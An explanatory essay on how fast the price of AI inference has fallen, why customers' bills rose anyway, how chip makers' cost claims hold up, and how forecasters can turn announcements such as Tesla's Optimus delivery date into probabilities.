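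Weighting explains some of the gap between the two hedonic indices. Zhu's main index weights all models equally, while Zhang and colleagues' index gives popular models more weight. This matters on OpenRouter, where ten models bring in 88% of the revenue in a typical week. In a check on 56 models in 2025, Zhu found that weighting by use increased the estimated price decline from about 7-fold a year to about 22-fold. Both figures are much higher than Zhang and colleagues' for the same marketplace, so 56 models are probably too few to measure the size of the effect.

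The measured rate also depends on the period, since Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons for finding a slower fall than Epoch AI: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they had far more models, and they left out the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason fits poorly with Epoch AI's finding. The other two are more convincing, especially the number of models, because a trend based on four or five prices can be very steep by chance.

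### How much do contaminated tests matter?

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. A small model can then appear to match a much better one, which makes the price of a given level of ability seem to fall more than it really has. Epoch AI thought that training with the tests in mind had become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines it measured began.

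A few models can influence many of the trends. Microsoft's Phi 4, at $0.12 per million tokens, set the final price in nine of the 21 trends in Epoch AI's data, including the 900-fold one. If its scores overstated its ability, all nine trends would be too steep.

But contamination probably doesn't explain most of the fall. Epoch AI also used Chatbot Arena, where people ask their own questions and choose the better of two answers, so developers have no fixed list of questions to train on. The price of matching GPT-4's rating there fell from $37.50 to $0.07 in 19 months, more than 50-fold a year. People may have rewarded a pleasant style as well as correct answers, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a fall.

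Zhu checked for contamination more formally. Ten older tests link the early and late parts of the ability scale, and Zhu could check nine of them. On six, newer models scored differently than their general ability would predict. Contamination would cause this, but other differences between newer and older models could too. Removing those six tests barely changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price. Under Zhu's main method, the estimate dropped from 1.7-fold to 1.4-fold, with an interval that included no fall. Under a simpler method, it dropped from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold.

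A hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so the rate can change while the order stays the same. In the simpler method, without the six tests, a given gain in ability added only about half as much to a model's price. The improvement in the models on sale was therefore worth less, and the measured fall in price was smaller.

### For whom does the claim hold?

Altman spoke of a given level of AI and Appenzeller of equivalent performance. Both phrases describe the price of a fixed level of ability, and on that reading they were about right. The claim also held up after they made it. Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold fall. A tenfold fall each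 year would have given about 30-fold over that period. Their average of 13-fold a year is a better guide to the general rate than this striking example.

A company that uses AI to sort customer emails could cut its cost per email about tenfold a year by switching to the cheapest adequate model every few months, at least for the first two years after some model became good enough for the job. Later falls would probably be closer to 5-fold or even 2-fold a year. The company would also have to keep testing new models, because a model that matches another's score on a science exam may not sort email equally well.

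A company that keeps using the same model will see very little of this price drop. Zhu's matched-model index fell about 7% a year, a rate at which a tenfold fall would take more than 30 years. The claim also doesn't apply to a company that always buys the best model available, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running record-setting models on their tests was rising.

The claim is hardest to judge for the long, open-ended jobs that makers promise agents will do, because most of the tests behind the tenfold figure are short questions with known answers. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also includes failed attempts, software to check the results and a person to approve them, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' result for software bugs comes closest to testing this, but it is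 too uncertain to settle the question.

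## What happened to users' bills and providers' costs?

Many customers' AI bills rose steeply while the price of a given level of AI was falling. Among businesses that use Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, average monthly spending on tokens was 13 times as high in January 2026 as a year earlier, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Token prices fell sharply from the spring onward, and by September businesses' spending on tokens had stopped growing.

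### How a bill can rise while prices fall

A bill for AI is three numbers multiplied together:

spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose a retailer uses GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in July 2026, to sort 100,000 customer emails a month. Each email takes 1,500 input tokens and 250 output tokens. Luna initially cost about $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so sorting an email cost about 0.3 cents. At the end of July, OpenAI cut both prices by 80% (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

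The retailer then asks Luna to look up each customer's order, draft a reply and check it, which takes ten times as many tokens. Later the retailer adds 50,000 chat messages a month.

| | Cost per task | Tasks per month | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 0.3 cents | 100,000 | $300 |
| After the cut, same work | 0.06 cents | 100,000 | $60 |
| Luna also drafts replies | 0.6 cents | 100,000 | $600 |
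| Luna also handles chat messages | 0.6 cents | 150,000 | $900 |

The bill tripled even though the price fell to a fifth, because 1/5 × 10 × 1.5 = 3. The retailer may be happy with this, since it now gets drafted replies as well as sorted emails.

The example uses the full price for every token, but agents reread their earlier steps many times, and sellers charge much less for input they have saved from an earlier request. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Chris Clark of OpenRouter gave this as one reason for the recent fall in token prices. A company that moves from short chats to long agent sessions can therefore pay less per token on average but more per task, even if no seller has changed a price.

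### The cost of using the best model

For customers who always use the best model, the cost of the same task has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on their three tests grew 3- to 18-fold a year, although prices per token were generally falling. In their example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, reaching the record score costs ten times as much as before.

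Under these estimates, a question that costs 1 cent today would cost between 9 cents and $3.24 in two years. The estimates rest on only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests. The data cover 2024 and 2025, when companies introduced reasoning models, which greatly increased the number of tokens per answer. That increase may not happen again on the same scale.

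Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress was associated with higher spending. Among good-value models on GPQA Diamond, scores rose about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. On mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the difference was only 15% to 20%. They suggest that mathematics and coding had gained more from reinforcement learning (here, training that rewards a model for correct answers), and that this training doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run.

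### Does reinforcement learning make AI permanently more expensive?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that reinforcement learning makes models more expensive to run, because it works mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. His paper *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes an early example in which a reasoning model wrote chains of thought about 30 times as long as before, and the extra length improved its scores much more than the training did at a fixed length. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it has to pay for the extra tokens every time someone asks a question.

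Ord then compared the effects of using more compute for inference and for reinforcement learning, based on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On the chart's logarithmic scale, the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning.

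Reinforcement learning was still worth expanding at first because companies did so little of it. Ord gives the example of a model whose reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as its pretraining, the earlier phase in which it learns to predict text. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two phases cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point. Most later gains would then have to come from using more computation for each answer, a cost that recurs with every use.

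Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) replied that although new abilities often arrive with long, expensive outputs, they don't stay expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year. At the most optimistic rate Epoch AI considered, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

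The reply also questioned the figure of 10,000. Ord had read slopes off a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison, the better of two methods had more than twice the slope of the other, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

Epoch AI acknowledges that small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in general use, so real savings may be smaller. But the example still counts against Ord's argument if the customer's job stays the same. A firm that wants an AI to sort invoices can wait for the price to drop. Ord is right that the burden lasts for a software company that gives each new model harder work, because it will pay the high initial price each time, even though each job gets cheaper after the company has moved on.

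Ord predicted that extra computing power would mostly go toward longer reasoning. That now looks less likely, because models have since become much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Epoch AI noted, however, that doing so may require larger models, which cost more per token.

A high cost per task can also be good value. If an agent does a job for $50 that would take a programmer eight hours at $100 an hour, it saves $750, provided the work is good. This is true even if last year's model cost only $5 to run on an easier job.

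### The price cuts of 2026

OpenAI's July cut came three weeks after it launched the GPT-5.6 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI lowered the price of the mid-range model, Terra, by 20% and left the price of the most expensive one, Sol, unchanged. On 22 September it launched GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. In about eleven weeks, the price of OpenAI's cheapest current model had fallen to a tenth for input and a twelfth for output.

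Ramp tracks what firms actually pay per million tokens for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported in September that this effective price had fallen 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68. A separate index from the data firm Silicon Data fell 54% between late May and late October.

Starting from a peak makes any fall look steeper, and neither index follows a fixed level of ability. If a firm moves half its work from an expensive model to a cheap one, the effective price drops although both models cost the same as before. This was part of what happened. The most advanced models' share of tokens in Ramp's data fell from 53% at its August peak to 45% in September, and some companies were making cheaper models the default for their staff. (The share was still higher than at the start of July.)

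Some analysts also attribute the fall in prices to customers switching to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Such switching can't directly explain the fall in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those two companies were competing hard with each other. Between 1 August and early September, the effective price of OpenAI's models fell 38%, to 48 cents, and that of Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

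### Have heavy users stopped spending more?

AI spending is extremely concentrated. In July the top 1% of firms spent about $7,400 per employee on AI and the median firm spent $11.95, according to Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. AI companies' revenue therefore depends on a small number of heavy users. In June, The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* reported that the top 1%'s spending had grown 14.1% in a month. In August it fell 9.7%, to $7,205 per employee.

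The August fall may largely disappear once late transactions are counted. Ramp had already raised its July figure from about $7,400 to $7,976 for that reason. A similar correction would put August at about $7,770, less than 3% below July. Many engineers also take holidays in August, which could explain some of the fall.

The evidence of a slowdown is stronger for businesses in general. Phillips reported in October that total token spending in Ramp's data had been flat for two months while the number of tokens kept rising, so extra use was only just offsetting lower prices. This isn't a sign that businesses are losing interest in AI, because a firm whose bill stays flat while its price falls 41% is buying about 70% more tokens. In late November Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, said the firms that used AI most were still slowing their spending the fastest.

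Managers had begun to set limits before then. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 customers for *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), published at the end of June. It found that token budgets had become normal, but that reports of companies hitting a wall were exaggerated.

Ramp's customers are more likely to use AI than typical American firms. In August 43.8% of them paid Anthropic, whereas the Census Bureau found in the spring that fewer than 20% of firms used any AI. Bills may still be rising at companies that started using AI later.

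### Do lower prices mean lower costs?

Not all of providers' costs have fallen. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices dropped, and concluded that the industry was "underwater" and sinking further. Memory chips were also scarce. The market research firm IDC said in December that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of the available capacity. These shortages matter because servers make up an estimated 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

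But higher chip rents don't necessarily make tokens more expensive to produce. The chip cost of a token is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and produces 3 million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $1. If the rent rises to $4 and better software doubles the output, a million tokens cost 67 cents.

Output seems to have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work, and its rent would have had to rise by more than 75% to cancel out that gain. The two price indices alone don't show that providers lose money on each token, or that their losses are growing.

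OpenAI attributed its July price cuts to efficiency. It said Sol, working under human direction, had helped reduce the cost of serving a model by 20% and had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, together they reduce costs by about 30%, well short of the 80% cut to Luna's price. OpenAI also mentioned years of other improvements, so it may still make a profit on Luna. It may also have accepted a smaller margin or a loss to compete with Anthropic and Chinese models.

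Predicting prices requires knowing whether providers' costs have fallen too. Suppose a million tokens cost 80 cents to produce and sell for $1, and a year later they sell for 50 cents. If the cost has fallen to 40 cents, the new price can last. If it has fallen only to 70 cents, the seller loses 20 cents per million tokens, and the price will probably rise when investors stop covering the loss. The customer sees the same 50% cut either way. Two popular models on OpenRouter have already become more expensive after launching at low prices.

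An AI company can also profit on every answer and still lose money overall, because it spends heavily on research and on training the next model. Its total losses are therefore weak evidence that its prices are below the cost of inference.

Open-weight models give a better check, since competition between hosts should keep their prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost to users of a given score fell almost as fast for these models as for all models, which suggests that most of the fall came from lower provider costs. On mock AIME, it fell only 4.7-fold a year for open-weight models, less than half the overall rate, so thinner margins may have played a larger part. These data end in November 2025, before the price war of 2026. A customer worried that a price is subsidised today could compare it with what several independent hosts charge for an open-weight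 model of similar ability.

### What chip makers promised

NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, announces a date and a cost reduction for each new generation. This cost is what the chips' owner pays to produce a token, and the owner doesn't have to pass any savings on to customers.

| Generation | Cost claim | Conditions | Promised availability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
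| Blackwell, announced March 2024 | Up to 25 times lower cost and energy use than the H100 | Language-model inference on a linked rack of 72 GPUs | From partners, starting in 2024 | Met, but only just |
| Rubin, announced January 2026 | Up to 10 times lower cost per token than Blackwell | Mixture-of-experts models | From partners in the second half of 2026 | Due by the end of December |

The words "up to" make both cost claims easy to meet. One favourable workload that reaches the figure is enough, even if most customers save half as much. A new chip's advantage varies with whether the provider runs it to serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. Both claims also have conditions. NVIDIA (2024) described Blackwell's 25-fold saving for a complete rack, so a buyer of eight-GPU servers should not expect it. NVIDIA (2026) limited Rubin's tenfold saving to mixture-of-experts models, which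 use only part of their network for each token. Many, but not all, large models work this way.

Independent tests of these claims now exist. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the company's public benchmark, formerly called InferenceMAX, which runs continuously on chips from several makers and which anyone can reproduce. NVIDIA's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data* cites benchmark results showing up to 35 times lower cost for Blackwell Ultra than for the H100's generation.

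That is better than the promised 25-fold improvement, but Blackwell Ultra is a later, faster version of the chip announced in 2024, and NVIDIA chose which result to quote. NVIDIA also reports that companies hosting models on Blackwell cut their cost per token by up to a factor of 10. A provider planning its budget would do better to start from the 10-fold figure and treat it as a best case.

General measures of hardware show much slower progress. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rises 49% a year, which implies a gain of about 2.2-fold over two years, roughly the time between the H100 and Blackwell. Performance per dollar counts raw calculations, while NVIDIA's cost per token also benefits from better software, faster links between chips and storing numbers with fewer bits.

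The result also depends on the kind of work tested. Many hardware tests use separate requests of a fixed length. SemiAnalysis explains that in a long agent session, the system has to keep the earlier conversation available, which can fill a chip's fast memory and force it to move data to slower storage. InferenceX now includes such sessions. Artificial Analysis has a similar test that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. For a company that runs agents, these results are more useful than a ratio from short requests.

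NVIDIA's dates have been more reliable than those for robotaxis or humanoid robots. NVIDIA had to correct a design flaw in Blackwell in 2024, but Dell shipped the first 72-GPU racks that November, within the promised year. Most customers waited longer. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said it was the first to make the racks generally available through the cloud, in February 2025. NVIDIA had said that Amazon, Google and Oracle planned to host such systems in 2024, so the slip factor for cloud customers was at least 1.1.

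Rubin's date is harder to grade because of how NVIDIA uses the phrase "full production". NVIDIA said in January 2026 that Rubin was already in full production, but Tom's Hardware reported at the time that volume production of complete Rubin racks would begin only in the second half of the year. NVIDIA later repeated the claim. It promised that partners would deliver working systems in 2026, and neither statement shows that they have. The January announcement also warned that NVIDIA would offer many of the products on a "when-and-if-available basis".

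## How should a forecaster turn an announcement into a probability?

A forecaster can turn an announcement into a question with a checkable answer, find out how often similar announcements came true, and then adjust for what is different about this one. For example, Tesla plans to deliver Optimus robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. Under the assumptions below, the chance that it does so on time is roughly 20%, and other reasonable assumptions give about 5% to 30%.

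### Write the question first

In October 2026, Lambert reported Musk's date as only "around" the end of 2027. A forecaster could make this checkable by asking whether, by 31 December 2027, a company that neither Tesla nor Musk controls will have received at least one Optimus robot that it bought or leased. The forecaster should also decide in advance what will settle the question, such as a customer's confirmation or a Tesla quarterly report.

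Excluding Musk's other companies matters because Tesla might merge with one of them, SpaceX. Tesla's chair said in December that merger talks were progressing but had not yet produced an agreement, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Without the exclusion, a robot sent to SpaceX would count as an outside delivery today but might not by the end of 2027.

Musk's December target of a very useful robot made at scale by about the same date needs a separate question with its own threshold, because Tesla could deliver one robot to one friendly factory and still be far from that target.

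Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped name the planning fallacy, took similar care when he asked a team how long it would need to write a school textbook. In his account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he defined completion as handing the finished book to Israel's Ministry of Education and had everyone write down an estimate separately so that they would not influence each other. The estimates ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years.

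### Choose more than one reference class

Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Despite knowing this, the expert had just given an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team carried on and took eight years, a slip factor of about 4 if its estimate was two years.

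Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the lesson into a procedure. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The class has to be large enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough for the cases to be comparable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had reviewed several hundred forecasts for transport projects and found none that used this method. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

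Several classes could fit Optimus:

| Reference class | Met on time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funded Kickstarter products | 25% | Mostly small, inexperienced makers |
| Software products announced from 1985 to 1995 | 53%, counting delays of up to three months | Omits products that never came out |
| Executives' predictions about driverless cars | 0 of 18 | One shared error, counted 18 times |
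| Other humanoid makers' promises that have come due | 3 of 4 | Hand-picked, and mostly about robots already in production |

Kahneman advised using more than one reference class and thinking harder if they disagree, as these do. The other humanoid makers mostly promised more units of a machine they could already sell, while Tesla still has to solve problems with its robot's hands, durability and AI. The driverless-car predictions also depended on unsolved technical problems, but they count as one failure. The Kickstarter figure of 25% is a reasonable starting point because those makers also promised products they had not finished developing.

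### Adjust for the speaker's record

A speaker's own record is usually too short to use directly. Someone who has set one deadline and missed it has a hit rate of 0%, but that doesn't make them certain to miss the next. A beta prior deals with this by adding imaginary past cases to the real ones.

The prior has two parameters, a and b. They work as if the forecaster had already seen the speaker keep a promises and break b. If the speaker then keeps k out of n real promises, the estimated hit rate is

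(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A prior with a = 1 and b = 3 gives a starting estimate of 25%, the Kickstarter rate. Musk has made five dated statements about Optimus that required useful work, large numbers of robots or outside customers. Four of the deadlines have passed unmet, and the fifth, for deliveries in the second half of 2026, will almost certainly be missed too. Counting all five as misses lowers the estimate to (1 + 0) / (1 + 3 + 5), or 11%. This estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval from under 1% to 31%.

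The prior's weight matters as well as its average:

| Prior | Estimate before seeing the record | Estimate after 0 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 50% | 14% |
| a = 1, b = 3 | 25% | 11% |
| a = 5, b = 15 | 25% | 20% |

The last prior counts as 20 past cases, so five real ones barely change it. A prior that strong would make sense for a forecaster with good data on very similar companies.

The choice of promises also changes the estimate. Tesla kept its promises to show a prototype and to start a production line. If those are the only two kept of the nine Optimus promises that have come due or will by the end of December, the estimate rises to 3/13, or 23%. But a delivery to a customer is more like the five failures. Those failures aren't independent, though, since the same unfinished robot caused all of them. If they count as only two independent cases, the estimate is 1/6, or 17%.

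### Model how late it might be

A hit rate gives the chance of meeting a deadline. To estimate how much longer a customer might wait if the deadline is missed, the forecaster also needs a distribution of slip factors.

A common choice is the log-normal distribution, which assumes that the logarithm of the slip factor follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Under this assumption, a project is as likely to take at least twice the median time as it is to take half of it or less. The log-normal curve is lopsided, with a long right tail, which suits projects because they can't take negative time but can take five or ten times as long as planned.

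It has two parameters, the median slip factor m and the standard deviation σ of the logarithm. The chance that the slip factor is at most s is

P(slip factor ≤ s) = Φ((ln s − ln m) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. Suppose m = 2 and σ = 0.7, which puts about two thirds of slip factors between 1 and 4. For an on-time arrival s is 1, so the formula gives Φ(−0.99), or 16%. The chance of arriving within twice the announced time is 50%, and within three times it is 72%.

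Musk's October statement gave Tesla about 14 months, so the model puts the chance of an outside delivery at 16% by the end of 2027, 50% by early March 2029 and 72% by May 2030. If the question had counted the first quarter of 2028 as "around the end of 2027", the chance would have been 24%.

These parameters are illustrative. Nobody has estimated them from a fair sample of announcements about robots, so it is worth seeing how much they matter:

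| Median slip factor | σ | On time | Within twice the time | Within three times | Within twice, if the deadline has passed unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 28% | 66% | 84% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8% | 50% | 79% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 16% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 24% | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 6% | 28% | 50% | 24% |

If the forecaster expects a project to be late, a larger σ raises the estimated chance that it will be on time, because a larger σ means the forecaster is less sure of the delay.

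Some evidence supports the log-normal shape. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, compared estimated and actual times in a set of software projects. The median slip factor was exactly 1, but the mean was 1.81 because a few projects took far longer than planned. If the distribution were exactly log-normal, those two numbers would imply a σ of about 1.1, wider than the 0.7 assumed here. Bernhardsson found that a curve with fatter tails than a log-normal fitted well. Under that curve, one project in a hundred takes at least 32 times its estimate, compared with about 10 times in the model for Optimus. This was only one dataset, and Bernhardsson doubted that it represented software development in general.

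The assumed median is 2, rather than the 1 found for those programmers' estimates, because a speaker may gain from announcing an early date and because announcements usually depend on several pieces of work. Bernhardsson shows that medians don't add up. If three tasks each have a median of one week and a σ of 1, the median for finishing all three in a row is about four weeks. A company that added up three unbiased estimates and announced three weeks would typically be a third late without having exaggerated anything.

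### Allow for projects that never finish

Every project in the log-normal model finishes eventually, but some real projects never do, so the forecaster has to add a separate chance of never finishing. The Kickstarter estimate was about 9%, Standish found that companies cancelled more than 30% of software projects, and the textbook expert remembered 40%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Optimus deliveries never happen. The log-normal curve then applies to the remaining 80%, so the chance of being on time falls from 16% to 13%, and the chance of arriving within twice the announced time falls from 50% to 40%.

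The chance that the product never comes rises as it gets later:

| Time passed without a delivery | Chance that it never comes |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The announced time | 23% |
| Twice the announced time | 33% |
| Three times the announced time | 47% |

Most projects miss their deadlines, so a missed deadline alone is only slight evidence that a project will never be finished. Taking three times as long as planned is much stronger evidence. *σ-driven project management* (Bernhardsson, 2022) applies the same model to the similar question of when managers should stop paying for a late project.

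### Update for progress and for time

A forecaster can most easily account for visible progress by using odds. A 13% chance is odds of 0.13 to 0.87, or about 0.15. The forecaster then estimates how many times as likely that progress would be if the product were going to arrive on time as it would be if it weren't, and multiplies the odds by that number.

The evidence on Optimus is mixed. Tesla is already building robots, so it could deliver a few to a customer at any time. But Musk expects to solve the remaining problems only around the end of 2027, which leaves no slack before the deliveries. If this evidence is one and a half times as likely when Tesla meets the date as when it misses, the odds rise to 0.22 and the probability to 18%. The ratio is a judgement, and someone else might choose 1 or 3, so it is better to round the answer to 20%.

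Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice when they adjust a probability by judgement. If they have already raised the median slip factor because of Musk's missed deadlines, those deadlines shouldn't lower the probability again. Problems that Musk described when he announced the date also deserve less weight than later news, because he presumably allowed for them.

A forecaster should also lower the probability as time passes without a delivery. In the basic model, which excludes cancellation, the chance of meeting the 2027 deadline falls from 16% now to about 13% if Tesla has delivered nothing by the end of June 2027, and to 8% if it has delivered nothing by the end of September. A signed contract with a delivery date would change the forecast far more than either of these delays. If Tesla misses the deadline, the chance of a delivery by March 2029 is about 40%, or 31% if the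 forecast starts with a 20% chance that Tesla never delivers.

Tesla has announced outside deliveries before, so the forecast depends on which announcement it is measured from. In April 2024, Musk hoped for them within about 20 months. Measured from then, a delivery at the end of 2027 would have a slip factor of about 2.2. Given that more than 31 months have already passed, the same model puts the chance of a delivery by the end of 2027 at 30%. The October date uses newer information, but restarting the clock with every new date ignores the earlier misses. A forecaster can reasonably calculate both probabilities and choose a value between them.

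### Score the forecasts

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions, University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines it as the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and forecasting 50% every time gives 0.25. The 20% forecast for Optimus will add 0.04 to the sum if Tesla misses the date and 0.64 if Tesla meets it.

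The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something they didn't believe. Lower scores are better, and forecasters always get their lowest expected score by giving the probability they believe. If someone thinks an event has a 16% chance, saying 16% gives an expected score of 0.134, while rounding down to 0% gives 0.16 and hedging at 50% gives 0.25.

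Brier's original score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern score for yes-or-no questions. In one example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% each time would have scored 0.42, a worse result. The forecasters therefore knew something beyond the base rate. Anyone forecasting product launches should also compare their score with what the base rate alone would have scored.

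They were also overconfident. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, when they gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. Brier suggested that such forecasters adjust their scale, and a forecaster can correct a company's stated confidence in the same way once there are enough cases.

### Treat costs as a trend with a growing error

A promised fall in price is different because prices are recorded every month. The forecaster can extend the measured trend and then estimate how far off that projection might be.

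Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how to do this. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log(costₜ) = log(costₜ₋₁) + μ + noiseₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling. A surprise in one year carries over into every later year, because the next change starts from the new cost. The forecast for τ years ahead starts from today's cost and continues the average past change for τ years.

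They also derived how the error should grow. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of the logarithm is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first part comes from new surprises piling up. The second comes from getting the rate itself slightly wrong, which does more damage the longer the forecast runs. With five past changes the expression is 1.2 for one year, 4.8 for three years and 30 for ten. A typical error, which grows with the square root, is therefore twice as large at three years as at one, and five times as large at ten.

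Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting from each past year, up to 20 years ahead, using only the five previous changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in the simplest version of the model. The model matched them only after Farmer and Lafond allowed good and bad years to come in runs. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

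The test was slightly biased in the method's favor, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for not clearly improving over the whole period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Still, the method gives a probability distribution rather than just a trend line. For solar panels, they expected the price to keep falling about 10% a year after 2013, but gave a roughly 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

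AI price declines of 3.4-fold or 10-fold a year are faster than any the method was tested on. Among the 53 technologies, the cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, at about 2.3-fold a year. Technologies that improved faster also had less predictable costs, and AI prices have only a few years of history.

The table shows how three yearly rates compound for a company that now spends $100,000 a year on AI and keeps doing the same work at the same quality:

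| Yearly fall | What the rate describes | Total fall in three years | Yearly bill after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Altman's claim about a given level of AI | 1,000-fold | $100 |
| 3.4-fold | Quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter | About 40-fold | About $2,500 |
| 1.7-fold | Quality-adjusted list prices | About 5-fold | About $20,000 |

The highest and lowest bills differ by a factor of about 200, so picking the wrong row is a bigger problem than random error, though random error could add to it. If one-year forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, three-year forecasts based on five past changes are typically off by a factor of about 2.25, so "40-fold" might mean anything from 17-fold to 90-fold.

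The same approach gives the probability that a price announcement will come true. Suppose a seller says that its quality-adjusted price will fall tenfold within a year, and the forecaster expects a 3.4-fold fall with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm. The chance of a tenfold fall is then about 4%. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to speed and volatility. One gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.6, and the other gives 0.95, which raises the chance to 13%. Over two years, the expected fall is more than 11-fold and the chance of reaching tenfold is a little over half, so a claim that will probably miss its date may still be only a year late.

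### Are reference classes arbitrary?

Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the inside view, a forecast based on the details of a case, from the outside view, a forecast based on the statistics of similar cases. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that people can choose the similar cases to suit themselves, and he calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". One person compares the arrival of self-improving AI with the inventions of farming and industry, another compares it with failed prophecies of a new world, and Yudkowsky could compare it with the origin of life. Each set of cases gives a different forecast, and a forecaster can't tell from the statistics which set is the right one to use.

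Yudkowsky accepts that the method works for students' homework. If a student has planned to finish assignments ten days early but has always finished one or two days early, the next assignment is similar enough to the earlier ones to be forecast from them. He objects to citing such studies as an authority to end arguments about events with no close precedent.

The economist Robin Hanson had debated this with Yudkowsky years earlier. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Hanson replied that cases don't have to be as alike as repeated draws to be usefully compared. He proposed a reference class for supposedly unique events, consisting of past cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had happened before. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson argued that people should compare how well different abstractions have worked in the past, and denied trying to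 cut the discussion short.

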